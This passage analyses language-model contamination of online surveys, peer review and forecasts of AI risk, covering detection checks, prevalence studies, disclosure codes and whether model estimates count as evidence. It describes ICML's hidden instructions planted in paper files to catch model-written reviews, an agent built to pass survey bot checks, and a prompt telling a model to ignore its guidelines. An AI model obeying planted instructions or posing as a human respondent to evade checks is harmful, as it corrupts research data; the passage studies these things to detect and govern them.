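| Visual illusions (Gordon) | 100% | 29% | 3% | 28% |
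| Attention checks (Gordon) | 32% | 14% | 2% | 20% |

Vendors often quote a check's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that were model-written in the vendor's own test. Gordon gives a precision of 98.7% and a false-alarm rate of 0.6% for a separate Prolific check that looks for pasted chatbot text. Precision depends on what share of the test's answers were model-written. In a survey where models wrote 1% of the answers, a check with that false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 63% if it caught every model-written answer, and less if it missed some.

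### Prevalence in paid surveys

Prolific funded *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study that used Prolific's agent check on its own samples and other companies' samples. Retraction Watch reports that the check flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 answers from 12 suppliers and about 16% of 400 answers from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks. The study's abstract instead describes 13 samples from 10 platforms and gives a range of 11% to 16% for MTurk.

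These results also show that the false-alarm rate in the 12 low samples can't have been much above 1%, because every false alarm is a flagged answer. This is a tighter limit than the earlier test gave, but the flagged answers in those samples could all be false alarms.

The flagged 16% may not be language models' answers. The flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three chatbots given the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon, the study's lead author, thinks most of the flagged answers came from old-fashioned scripted bots.

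The figure was much higher in a survey of about 800 Prolific users by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, where 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. According to Zulkey (2024), *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, about a quarter of participants did so sometimes and fewer than 10% very frequently. The most common reason they gave was needing help to express their thoughts.

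The 34% and the figure of under 1% can both be right, because the first is a share of people who had ever had help from a model and the second is a share of surveys that a program seemed to have completed. If a third of participants used a chatbot for one open-ended answer in ten, about 3% of open-ended answers would involve a model, but a check for automated browsers would find none of them because a person was at the keyboard. The Prolific study did find people using language models on open-ended or difficult questions. Its abstract describes the evidence as consistent with earlier work but gives no rate.

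Estimates for a single marketplace can depend heavily on the measure. In summer 2025, Xu and Malkin flagged 41 of 49 MTurk participants (84%), mostly for copying and pasting, but Prolific's automation check later flagged at most 16% on MTurk. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin flagged 4 of 50, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 19%. None of their 150 Prolific participants admitted using a model, although Xu and Malkin had told them that the answer would not affect their pay. Self-reports about the current survey therefore look less trustworthy than those about past habits.

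Looser measures give higher estimates. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, observed up to 45% of participants copying or pasting text. Xu and Malkin treat this as an upper limit, since people copy and paste for many reasons.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* comes closest to contradicting the Prolific study. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests designed to detect agents, compared with 2.4% of people who took them in person. If q is the share of participants who fail, the formula for the contamination share is

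e = (q − f) / (h − f)

With a false-alarm rate f of 2.4% and tests that catch every agent, the platforms' contamination shares would be about 4% to 40%. But people who take a test in person probably pay more attention than people paid a dollar to take it at home. If 6% of real participants fail the tests through carelessness, the best platform may have had no agents. Carelessness is less likely to account for the 41% failure rate on the worst platform, but it is unclear how much of that rate is due to language models rather than cruder bots or inattention.

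### The dispute over Westwood's study

Much of this research responds to a 2025 study by the political scientist Sean Westwood. His test agent passed nearly all standard checks, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). He tested what an agent can do, while the Prolific study estimates how often agents take part in real surveys, so the two findings are compatible. The disagreement is mostly over how worried survey researchers should be.

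Westwood told Retraction Watch that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome. The company sells access to participants, and two of the study's authors work for it. He also objected that outsiders cannot verify the results, because Prolific has not given them access to its check. He had declined an invitation to collaborate on the study.

Rothschild and colleagues make a similar complaint about Westwood, who withheld his agent's code. They also argue that he conflates people who get help from a chatbot, bots that complete a single survey, and bots that avoid removal from a managed panel. His evidence concerns a single survey, and they point out that companies such as Prolific also monitor accounts and devices across many surveys. Gordon is one of the reply's five authors, and another used to advise Prolific, as the reply discloses. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected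 the reply in May 2026.

Both complaints about secrecy are reasonable, but so are the likely motives for it, since publishing the agent could help fraudsters and would make the check easier to defeat if it were published too. An independent laboratory could test Westwood's agent against Prolific's check without releasing either. Until someone does, the check's perfect score applies only to the five agents Prolific chose, including one it built to avoid detection.

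Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that unusual response times in their data from online psychology experiments might mean bots had taken part. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* replied that unusual times do not imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the original team accepted that its evidence was insufficient but still considered such studies vulnerable.

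Rilla and colleagues (2026) argue that modest pay and the cost of running agents have helped keep agents rare, and that current prevalence is a poor guide to future prevalence because those costs are falling. Gordon, who considers poor-quality data from humans the bigger problem, told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

### AI use among experts

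The best evidence about experts comes from peer review. Reviewers for AI conferences come from much the same population that AI Impacts surveys, and a review combines written reasons with a numerical score, much as a LEAP forecast combines a rationale with a probability.

The organisers of ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, divided reviewers into a group that could use language models for some purposes and a group that had agreed not to use them at all. The organisers then hid instructions in each paper's file, telling any language model that read it to include two particular phrases in the review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would hardly ever use both by chance.

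The method caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model. They had written 795 reviews, about 1% of the conference's total. That total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use models, so the rate among those who had agreed not to was higher. The organisers estimated the probability of at least one false accusation at 0.0001. They say the method may catch only the most careless cases, in which a reviewer gives the file to a chatbot and pastes the output, so the number of violations was probably larger.

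A text classifier gave a much higher figure for ICLR 2026, another AI conference. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that language models wrote 15,899 reviews in full and contributed to more than half of all reviews. Pangram sells the classifier, which is a reason for caution. But when the company ran it on reviews from 2022, it classified none of them as fully generated. Even a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would account for only about 70 of the 15,899. The classifier's distinction between heavy editing and full generation is less certain.

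Reviews with more AI involvement also gave papers higher scores. Emi concludes that reviewers were relying on AI to judge the papers as well as to write the reviews. If so, they were like survey respondents who copy a chatbot's probability. Alternatively, lenient or hurried reviewers may be more likely to use a chatbot, in which case the scores could still be their own.

Other professionals may behave differently. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes a survey of lay people, law students and lawyers in which Pangram's classifier marked all 456 written comments as human. But the comments were optional, and someone who uses a chatbot to finish a survey quickly has little reason to write one.

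People are probably more tempted to use a language model for peer review than for the AI Impacts survey. Reviews require long text, and many ICML reviewers had papers of their own at stake, whereas researchers who found the survey tedious could ignore the invitation, as most did. LEAP falls somewhere between the two, since it has regular deadlines, asks for written reasons and pays participants. Applying the 21% figure to either survey would be a guess, because it comes from a different task, and there seem to be no published measurements of how many respondents consulted a model.

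Professional forecasters often use language models openly. Metaculus acknowledges that its professionals do, and Good Judgment argues for combining superforecasters with AI. Neither has published how often forecasters adopt a model's number as their forecast.

Organisers of an expert survey could learn more by interviewing a random part of the sample live and comparing those answers with the rest. This would measure how model-written answers affect the aggregate without accusing anyone, but it would detect only large effects. In the earlier illustration, where models wrote a fifth of the answers, the mean fell by 1.2 points. If answers varied as much as the researchers' did, a survey would need more than 5,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. AI Impacts received 1,321 answers to the question in total.

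## Rules on admitting, labelling and disclosing model answers

Nobody can reliably tell from a probability alone whether a model produced it, so organisers of surveys and forecasting sites depend on rules and on people following them honestly. Existing rules deal fairly well with registered bots and with samples that researchers generate on purpose, but they hardly cover a person who asks a chatbot for a number and submits it.

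### Forecasting platforms

By default, Metaculus leaves bots out of all its aggregates, including the community prediction. When an aggregate counts them, the sidebar shows the label "Include Bots".

Metaculus has separate general competition rules on who can win prizes. It last changed them in June 2025, and they were still on its site in summer 2026. Bots cannot win prizes unless a particular contest allows it. People may use AI tools as long as their final forecasts "reflect their own decisions and understanding", and the rules do not require them to disclose that use.

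Contests differ in how they treat bots. According to Metaculus, bots could compete in the Metaculus Cup in summer 2026 but not win its prizes. They could win money in a smaller contest that summer called Market Pulse. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* invited people to create bot accounts.

Bot developers have to disclose far more than human forecasters do. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* required each bot to post its reasoning with every forecast. Developers had to share their code or a description of how the bot worked, and let Metaculus staff inspect the code. To receive a prize, they also had to fill in a survey about their methods. No human could intervene in a bot's forecasts, whereas the rules for people allow someone with an ordinary account to review and adjust a model's forecasts.

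Metaculus records each forecaster's probability separately, so it can leave bots out of the median, as it does by default. A prediction market cannot do the same, because its price comes from trades, and people decide what to trade after seeing prices that bots have already moved. Deleting the bots' trades afterwards would not show what the price would have been without them. A market can instead label bots or bar them from trading.

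### Expert panels

Murphy and colleagues explain that human and language-model judges both score the rationales of LEAP's expert panelists to award prizes, using criteria that the organisers keep secret to prevent gaming. If the models give higher scores to prose like their own, panelists who write with a chatbot will have an advantage.

LEAP also resolves some questions using its panelists' later answers. For example, panelists will vote on whether artificial general intelligence exists. If they consult chatbots before voting, the chatbots' answers will influence which of today's forecasts are counted as correct.

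LEAP's organisers found that 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, compared with 14% of those invited. Giving these respondents less weight barely changed the results. The organisers could adapt this check by asking panelists in each survey whether they had used a language model, then comparing the forecasts of those who had with the rest.

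### Professional codes and journals

*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices*, which the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) revised in June 2026, defines participants as human beings and reserves words such as "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from people. Researchers who mix simulated respondents with real ones must say so clearly, explain how they generated the simulated answers, and report the number of human responses. They must also state what they used AI for and whether people checked its output.

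AAPOR expects all survey researchers, not just its members, to follow its code, which covers surveys of people in particular occupations, such as AI researchers. A team that added simulated experts to such a survey would have to disclose this. Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, which questioned only language models, would need a different name.

The international code from ICC/ESOMAR (2025), which represent businesses and the research industry, is looser. Researchers must tell clients whenever they use synthetic data, but must tell the public only if AI or synthetic data played "a significant role". The code does not define "significant". Model answers could double the AI Impacts survey's median while making up less than 6% of the total, a share that a researcher could honestly consider insignificant. A better test would be whether the model answers changed the published result.

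*Psychological Science*'s *Submission Guidelines*, updated in June 2026, require any study that collects data online without direct supervision to describe how it prevented or detected AI-generated answers, which kinds its methods can catch, and which they are likely to miss. Authors must also discuss trade-offs. For example, blocking copy and paste makes it harder to use a chatbot, but it also removes a possible sign that someone used one.

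The journal requires authors who took no precautions to explain why that is unlikely to matter, and it accepts a closed sample as one reason. Authors who invite named AI researchers to a survey could give that reason, but it would be weak because those researchers can still consult a chatbot.

AAPOR's code also has no rule about respondents' use of AI, though it requires researchers to disclose their own. An AI-assisted respondent is a human participant, so the answer counts as a human response even if a model supplied the number. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) wrote *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, the AAPOR task force report behind many of the new rules. They acknowledge that their standard assumes a clear boundary between human and AI-generated responses. They expect future technology to blur that boundary, but respondents who use AI are already blurring it.

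### A person who adopts a model's number

Suppose an AI researcher would have put the risk of extinction at 3%. Before answering, she asks a chatbot and gets an answer of 10%, with reasons. She finds the reasons convincing and submits 10%.

Metaculus would allow this because the forecast reflects her own decision and understanding. If she had copied the number without reading the reasons, she would have broken the rule, but the aggregate would be the same and nobody else could tell which she had done. The rule therefore does little to protect the aggregate, though it makes sense for awarding prizes, where the issue is whether she did her own work.

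Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* uses the term "AI-assisted participation" for real people who generate content with AI. Rilla and colleagues distinguish partial mediation, where a model helps with some of the task, from full delegation, where it does the whole task. The researcher's case is partial mediation, but so is having a chatbot correct a rationale's grammar without changing the estimate. For an aggregate of probabilities, it would be more useful to classify answers by whether the model changed the estimate.

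A good argument for counting her answer is that a survey of beliefs should record what people believe, and she now believes 10%. People also form beliefs by reading and talking to colleagues, and a pollster would not discard the answer of a researcher who changed her mind after a lecture.

A respondent who asks a chatbot about a survey question might never have done so if the survey had not arrived, in which case the survey has changed the belief it was meant to measure. This matters little if one respondent does it, or if many respondents each ask a different colleague. But if hundreds of them ask the same few chatbots, the survey will partly measure those chatbots' answers. In a forecast, the shared source also makes respondents' errors more alike, so each answer adds less information.

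Organisers could ask respondents for one estimate before they consult a model and another after, along with the model's name and the number it gave. Metaculus already does something similar by hiding the community prediction for a while when a question opens, so that the earliest forecasts do not influence later ones too much.

Asking twice takes more of respondents' time and relies on their honesty, though experts might be more candid than the paid participants in Xu and Malkin's study. A ban relies on honesty too, and hundreds of ICML reviewers broke one. A ban also gives people who break it a reason to hide their AI use, so organisers would probably learn less about that use than if they allowed AI and asked.

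### Models' influence after the bots are removed

Excluding registered bots may remove only a small part of models' influence. Suppose 100 people working alone would give an event an average probability of 4%. Forty of them, who are otherwise typical of the group, adopt a chatbot's estimate of 10%. The average for all 100 people becomes

0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 10% = 6.4%

Twenty registered bots also forecast 10%, which brings the average of all 120 forecasts to 7%. Without any model influence, the average would be 4%. Excluding the bots lowers it from 7% to 6.4%, which removes a fifth of the models' effect.

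Prize rules may make this worse, because a developer whose bot forecasts well cannot win the Metaculus Cup with it but could enter its forecasts through an ordinary account. Simply copying the numbers would break the rules, but Metaculus would find it hard to prove that the forecasts were not the developer's own decisions.

### Whether to exclude, separate or pool

An organiser who knows which answers came from models can leave them out, publish them separately or combine them with the human answers. The best choice depends on how the results will be used.

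Excluding model answers suits measurements of opinion. *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026) reports that Pew Research Center does not use AI to simulate public opinion. FiftyPlusOne, which averages other people's election polls, commits in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* to leaving synthetic data out of both its averages and its election forecasts.

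Excluding bots is a greater loss for forecasts, because teams of the best bots are now nearly as accurate as professional forecasters. Leaving them out could make the published probability less accurate. Exclusion also works only on declared bots, and it gives developers who want to influence the aggregate a reason not to declare theirs.

Reporting separate aggregates for humans and models keeps the information from both. Metaculus already calculates separate aggregates when it compares teams of bots and professionals. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, the platform also runs major models with a fixed prompt on most of its open questions and ranks them on their own leaderboard. A question about AI risk could therefore show a human median beside a model median.

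Reporting separate numbers for people and models lets readers choose whichever they prefer. Readers may also treat agreement between the two as confirmation, but people have consulted models and models have read people's published forecasts, so the agreement could only reflect copying.

Pooling aims for the most accurate forecast by giving each group a weight based on its track record. Write a for the typical error of the human aggregate, b for that of the bots' aggregate, and ρ for the correlation between the two errors. If neither group errs consistently in one direction, the weight on the bots that minimises the expected squared error is

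w = (a² − ρab) / (a² + b² − 2ρab)

If the typical error is 10 points for people and 12 for bots, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the bots should get 32% of the weight. The combined forecast then has a typical error of 9.3 points, which is better than people alone. Adding the bots no longer helps when the correlation reaches the ratio of the people's typical error to the bots', which is 0.83 here. Above that point the formula gives the bots a negative weight, and an organiser who wants to avoid negative weights should leave them out. The correlation rises as more people rely on the same models as the bots, which reduces the benefit of pooling.

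Weighting people by track record has not had very encouraging results. Metaculus used to publish a second aggregate that adjusted and weighted each user's forecasts with a statistical model. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the community prediction. Metaculus retired it in November 2024. Weighting might help more if bots and people differ more from each other than Metaculus users did, but a bot's record can become outdated when its developer replaces the underlying model.

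Nobody has a track record on extinction questions, so any weights would have to be based on track records in other subjects. Separate aggregates for humans and models are the better choice for these questions, because the organiser does not have to decide how much weight to give a model's answers.

### What a disclosure should contain

Rothschild and colleagues propose two levels of disclosure. The minimum, which AAPOR has adopted, covers what the AI did, how people checked it, and how many humans responded. A longer list, which they urge journals to require, adds the details needed to repeat the work. The table combines the most relevant items with others that matter for estimates of AI risk.

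| Item | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact name, version and reasoning setting | Two models in the same simulated expert panel gave estimates that implied a nearly 19-fold difference in attempted attacks |
| Prompt | Full text, including any assigned role and standing instructions | A list of possible causes may raise the estimate |
| Date | When the model answered | Developers update and replace models |
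| Runs | Number of runs, temperature and method of combining answers | Chance differences between runs made up 46% of the variation among single answers in Kauk's study |
| Sources | Web access, supplied documents, and any human forecasts or market prices | The model may have copied a published estimate |
| Share | Number of answers from people, from models and of unknown origin, with each group's share of the weight | A small share can move a median |
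| Assistance | What respondents were told about using AI, and how many reported using it | Human answers may contain a model's estimate |
| Results | Median, mean and spread with and without the model answers | Readers can see whether the model answers mattered |

Kauk's study of 241 models meets most of these requirements, since it gives the models, month, prompt and number of runs, and reports that the models had no web access. Both of the task force's lists omit the last requirement, to report results with and without the model answers, although this is the quickest way for a reader to judge their effect. In the earlier illustration, where models wrote a fifth of the answers to the AI Impacts survey, the median would be about 9% with the model answers and 5% without them.

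Rothschild and colleagues advise against reporting the number of AI instances, because the count is often ambiguous, the instances are not independent, and technical details such as retries can change the total. Yet their example disclosure for a simulated study begins by giving the number of synthetic responses as 500. Their advice is sound if readers would mistake that number for a sample size, and they rightly warn in the same disclosure that synthetic responses cannot produce a margin of error. But when a dataset mixes human and model answers, readers need the number of model answers to work out what share came from models.

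Often nobody knows which answers came from models, so the organisers cannot remove them and recalculate. They can still give a range for the human median if they have an estimate of the share. Suppose models wrote 100 of 1,000 answers. Of the 900 human answers, 450 lie on each side of the human median. The 100 model answers could all lie above it, all below it, or on both sides, so the human median must be between about the 450th and 550th answers in the sorted list. With a contamination share e, it lies between these percentiles of the published answers:

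50 × (1 − e) and 50 × (1 + e)

In the AI Impacts survey, the published answers to the general extinction question reach 10% at about the 53rd percentile. If models had written 6% of them, the researchers' own median could have been anywhere between the 47th and 53rd percentiles of the published answers, or from 5% or less to 10%. If organisers publish every answer with names removed, readers can repeat this calculation for whatever share of model-written answers they find plausible.

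## Whether a model's answer is evidence about AI risk

Readers who know that an estimate came from a language model still have to decide whether it should change their minds. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, compares a person who looks outside and says that it is raining with a recording of the same sentence. The rain is part of the reason the person says it. The recording would sound the same on a dry day, so it gives no information about today's weather.

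A model's answer is evidence about AI risk to the extent that the answer would have been different if the risk were different. Šekrst applies the same test to models' statements about themselves.

### How far an answer should move an estimate

The risk of extinction from AI depends on facts such as how hard advanced AI is to control. Suppose these facts are equally likely to be bad, which would make the risk 20%, or good, which would make it 2%. The overall risk is then 11%.

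A model now gives a high estimate. How much this matters depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of such an answer if the facts are bad divided by the chance of it if they are good. Multiplying the odds that the facts are bad by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 4 changes the odds from 1:1 to 4:1 and raises the overall risk from 11% to 16.4%. A ratio of 1.2 raises it only to 11.8%, and a ratio of 1 leaves it at 11%, however confident the answer sounds.

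Many philosophers deny that a machine can give testimony. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind this view: a witness must intend to inform, be answerable for what they say, and be able to betray a listener's trust. He proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for statements that a machine produces without direct human involvement and that seem to the listener like a person's.

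This dispute matters less here than it might seem, because something can be evidence without being testimony, as a barometer's reading is evidence of a coming storm. But people often believe a human expert because she has a reputation to lose, and they don't have that reason to believe a chatbot. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that the ways people judge familiar sources do not work for chatbots. Anyone who cites a model's estimate therefore needs some other reason to think the estimate depends on the facts.

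*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) separates claims that a reader can check directly, such as a proof, from claims that the reader has to take on trust. Kauk's models gave a short explanation with each probability. A new and sound argument in one of those explanations would be valuable even if the model had copied the probability, because readers could check the argument themselves.

### The case that models only repeat published opinion

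In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett asks when a second opinion adds anything to the first. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam without thinking about it. Anyone who knows this can predict Chad's answer from Beth's, so the two answers together are no stronger evidence than Beth's alone.

Many matching answers can provide no more evidence than one even when nobody has copied. Barnett imagines millions of people who separately learned the same method for telling male chickens from female ones. The method is right 90% of the time and nobody ever misapplies it, so they always agree, and a million of their verdicts provide no more evidence than one. Something similar may be true of language models trained on much the same text.

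Another of Barnett's cases is closer to a model that has read the surveys. Dawn asks three reliable friends for their answers and adopts the most popular one. She may be right more often than any of them, but someone who already knows the friends' answers learns nothing from hers. Adding randomness doesn't make a copied answer more informative. If Chad copies Beth's answer but writes the opposite whenever he rolls a six, someone who already knows Beth's answer learns only whether he rolled a six.

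A model that reported the average of published estimates, with some random variation, would give no new information to a reader who had seen those estimates. Kauk thinks his models produced their median of 10% in roughly this way, and writes that the answers "are not independent judgments".

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that a person can depend on a source and still think critically about it. Barnett accepts that this makes a difference if the person might have disagreed. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad, who copies her, notices and corrects half of her mistakes. If they end up with the same answer, the chance that it is right is about 91%, compared with about 83% for Beth alone.

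A model could add information in the same way if it sometimes rejected published estimates for good reasons. Kauk's results show little sign of this, since longer reasoning barely changed the average estimate. But agreement with published opinion does not prove copying either. Two students who work separately and are each right five times in six will agree on about 72% of yes-or-no questions, because both are usually right. A teacher can check for copying by looking for shared mistakes, but we can't do this for estimates of extinction risk because nobody knows which answers are mistakes.

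### The case for a model as a summary

A model's estimate that adds nothing for a specialist can still be informative for a reader who has never seen a survey of AI researchers. Models can therefore repeat published opinion and also summarise it well.

A model may also have processed more of the relevant literature than most experts have. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning about how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. According to the paper's table, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which doesn't match the table.)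 The figure was 33% for the alignment problem, the general difficulty of making AI do what people intend.

The people least worried about catastrophe tended to be the least familiar with these ideas. Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of their lack of concern, though people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject. Only about 10% of those he invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme. Still, if many experts answer surveys without knowing the main arguments, a source that covers those arguments could be worth consulting.

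However, a model trained on a wide range of text won't necessarily summarize opinion fairly. People who think human extinction from AI is a serious possibility probably write much more about it than people who think the idea is silly, which would overrepresent their view in the training text. A single answer such as 10% also hides how much people disagree. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it near zero.

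Field found that his respondents' opinions fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other treating it as an agent they may be unable to control. If a model explained how each assumption leads to a different estimate, readers could check its reasoning, which would be more useful to them than the probability it gave.

### The case from a good forecasting record

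A forecaster whose probabilities were unrelated to outcomes could not do well on hundreds of questions. The best bots now do about as well as professionals in forecasting tournaments, so their forecasts on those questions must depend on facts about the world. One could argue that an extinction estimate from such a bot deserves as much respect as one from a top human forecaster.

That argument depends on whether accuracy on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. The best evidence so far is the Forecasting Research Institute's September 2025 review of its existential risk tournament, which found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on resolved questions and their views on long-term risk.

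The review also shows how forecasters can do well on short-term questions without insight into catastrophes. Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about things that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change will score well on such questions until an unprecedented disaster happens.

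The missing correlation is weaker evidence than it first appears that forecasting skill doesn't carry over to questions about extinction. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and a score based on at most 38 questions depends a lot on luck. If the true correlation between forecasting skill and views on extinction is 0.3, and luck accounts for three quarters of the variation in scores, the expected correlation between scores and views is 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. That is about the smallest correlation distinguishable from zero with 169 participants. The tournament therefore gives no support for trusting the most accurate forecasters on extinction, but it doesn't rule out a modest link between skill and views.

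Forecasting skill may carry over better to parts of the problem. Any estimate of extinction risk depends partly on how fast AI will improve, and forecasts of that can be checked. On average, the tournament's superforecasters gave a probability of 9.7% to the results that AI later achieved on four tests, while domain experts gave 24.6%. Someone whose estimate of extinction risk was low because they expected slow AI progress now has a reason to raise it. A model that has forecast AI progress well would deserve some trust on that part of the question, but not necessarily on whether people could control the resulting systems.

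### Two forecasts of an AI treaty

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked two specialised AI forecasting systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. These forecasts contradicted Alexander's hopes. His movement, which campaigns on AI safety, had recently put much of its money and energy into achieving such a treaty.

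He did not accept the forecasts. He thought the question was probably unlike those the systems are good at, and that AI experts, including safety advocates, have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have. He also admitted that it looked bad to reject AI forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views.

Alexander's second reason is weak in this case. The experts did better at predicting AI's capabilities, but a treaty depends largely on diplomacy and domestic politics. His first reason is stronger, because there are few comparable treaties to learn from. His account also gives no deadline for the treaty, so the forecasts are hard to interpret and may never resolve.

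These forecasts, though, are better evidence than a model's estimate of extinction risk in that they are more likely to change if the facts change. If the two governments were close to a treaty, there would probably be signs of it in the news, and a system that searches the news would probably give a higher number. A model without search would have no comparable signs that AI was going to be uncontrollable.

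A person can also give a forecast partial weight instead of adopting or rejecting it. Suppose a campaigner thinks the treaty has a 10% chance and decides, before seeing any forecasts, to give AI systems a third of the weight. Fixing the weight in advance prevents her from trusting the systems only when she likes the answer. Averaging in log-odds, which suits small probabilities, would lower her estimate to 5.4%. She could reasonably keep campaigning at that probability, or even at 1%, if the benefit were large enough.

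Alexander's other test question was whether the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch answered 7%, Preseen 8.8%, and a human superforecaster 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question. This agreement suggests that the systems can imitate good human judgment on a long-term question, but it doesn't show that the judgment is right, which nobody will know until 2040.

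### The weight of a model beside a human panel

The formula for pooling bots with people also gives the best weight for a single model's estimate beside a human panel's. It comes from the variance of the combined error. With a weight of w on the model, typical errors of s_h for the panel and s_m for the model, and a correlation of ρ between their errors, that variance is

(1 − w)²s_h² + w²s_m² + 2w(1 − w)ρs_h s_m

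The best weight makes this as small as possible. The table shows the results when the panel's typical error is 1 and the model's is 1.2.

| Correlation between errors | Weight on the model | Typical error of the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.998 |

If the panel's errors and the model's have a correlation of 0.2, adding the model's answer reduces the typical error by 16%. If the correlation is 0.8, the reduction is only 0.2%, so there is little reason to ask the model. When the panel answers 5% and the model 10%, combining them in log-odds gives 6.6% with a correlation of 0.2 and 5.3% with a correlation of 0.8.

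When the correlation between the model's error and the panel's error is 0.83, the model's estimate gets zero weight because its error behaves like the panel's error plus unrelated noise. Above 0.83, the model tends to exaggerate the panel's mistakes, so a model estimate higher than the panel's would suggest that the panel's estimate was too high.

Independence can matter almost as much as accuracy. Adding a model that is as accurate as the panel, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the panel's, reduces the typical error by 5%. Adding a model with twice the panel's typical error and a correlation of 0.2 reduces it by 4%. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) reaches a similar conclusion for larger groups, where the value of adding another correlated source can fall very quickly.

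For extinction, nobody knows any of the three quantities in the formula, or whether the estimates are unbiased. The formula is mainly useful here for showing that an advocate of model estimates would have to establish both that a model is accurate and that its errors differ from those of the people whose opinions it learned from.

### Double counting

In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) give the example of two friends who each say there will be a thunderstorm tomorrow. If both got this from the same radio forecast, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears.

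Suppose the chance of a storm is 10%, and the radio is five times as likely to predict a storm when one is coming as when one isn't. A storm forecast raises that chance to 36%. A listener who treats the friends as two independent sources will multiply the odds by five twice and get 74%.

Readers can make the same mistake with a survey and a model that has learned its results. Suppose a panel puts the risk at 5%. A model would have answered 15% from the arguments alone, but it gives the panel's figure equal weight and reports 10%. A reader who averages the panel and the model gets 7.5%, which gives the panel three quarters of the weight when she meant to give it half. If she knew how the model had combined the two numbers, she could recover the 15% and decide how much weight to give it, but in practice neither she nor the model's developer knows.

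Models and panelists can also influence each other. Suppose the panel's estimate starts at 4% and the models' at 12%. Each year, new models move halfway towards the panel's last estimate, while the panel, some of whose members consult models, moves a quarter of the way towards the models' last estimate. After two years the panel is at 6.5% and the models are at 7%, and both are approaching about 6.7%. The two groups now nearly agree, although neither has learned anything new about AI.

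Pilditch and colleagues explain that standard tools for combining evidence work well with a few sources but fail when those sources exchange information. Treating each year as a separate step could help, but an analyst would need records of who had consulted which model and what each model had learned, which few people keep.

Dependent answers can still be informative, however. Pilditch and colleagues note that repeated readings from one instrument can show that it is producing more than noise. Similarly, five matching answers from one model show that its answer is stable but cannot show that it is right.

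### Developers' influence on the answer

Developers can shape a model's answer without knowing whether it is true. Šekrst traced how this happens with models' denials that they are conscious, using OLMo 2, a small model whose developers have released its training data and the versions saved at each stage. The phrase "as an AI language model" appeared 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close substitute for the original training text, and about 2,660 times per billion in the example conversations that developers later used to turn the model into an assistant.

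Asked directly, the finished model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. Šekrst concludes that neither answer is evidence about consciousness, because nothing in the study connects either answer to whether the model is conscious. The same reasoning would apply to a model trained to sound reassuring or alarmed about AI risk.

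In reply to a related argument, *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that no kind of training leaves testimony untainted, and that people readily accept what AI systems tell them about other subjects. This is a fair point, since training can also make answers more accurate. People who rate a model's answers can check what it says about the capital of Australia, and a developer can reward forecasts that prove accurate. But no rater can check an estimate of extinction risk, so training that directly rewards particular estimates can reward only what the raters or the developer prefer.

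Alexander worries that developers or governments might bias AI forecasts, and suggests that prediction markets would expose this because biased systems would lose money to accurate ones. Markets could expose bias in forecasts about elections this way, but not in forecasts about extinction.

### What a model might know about itself

A model could have information about its own workings that its training text lacks. Kauk raises the possibility that more capable models base their estimates partly on what they themselves can do. If so, their answers might be evidence even to someone who has read everything published about AI risk.

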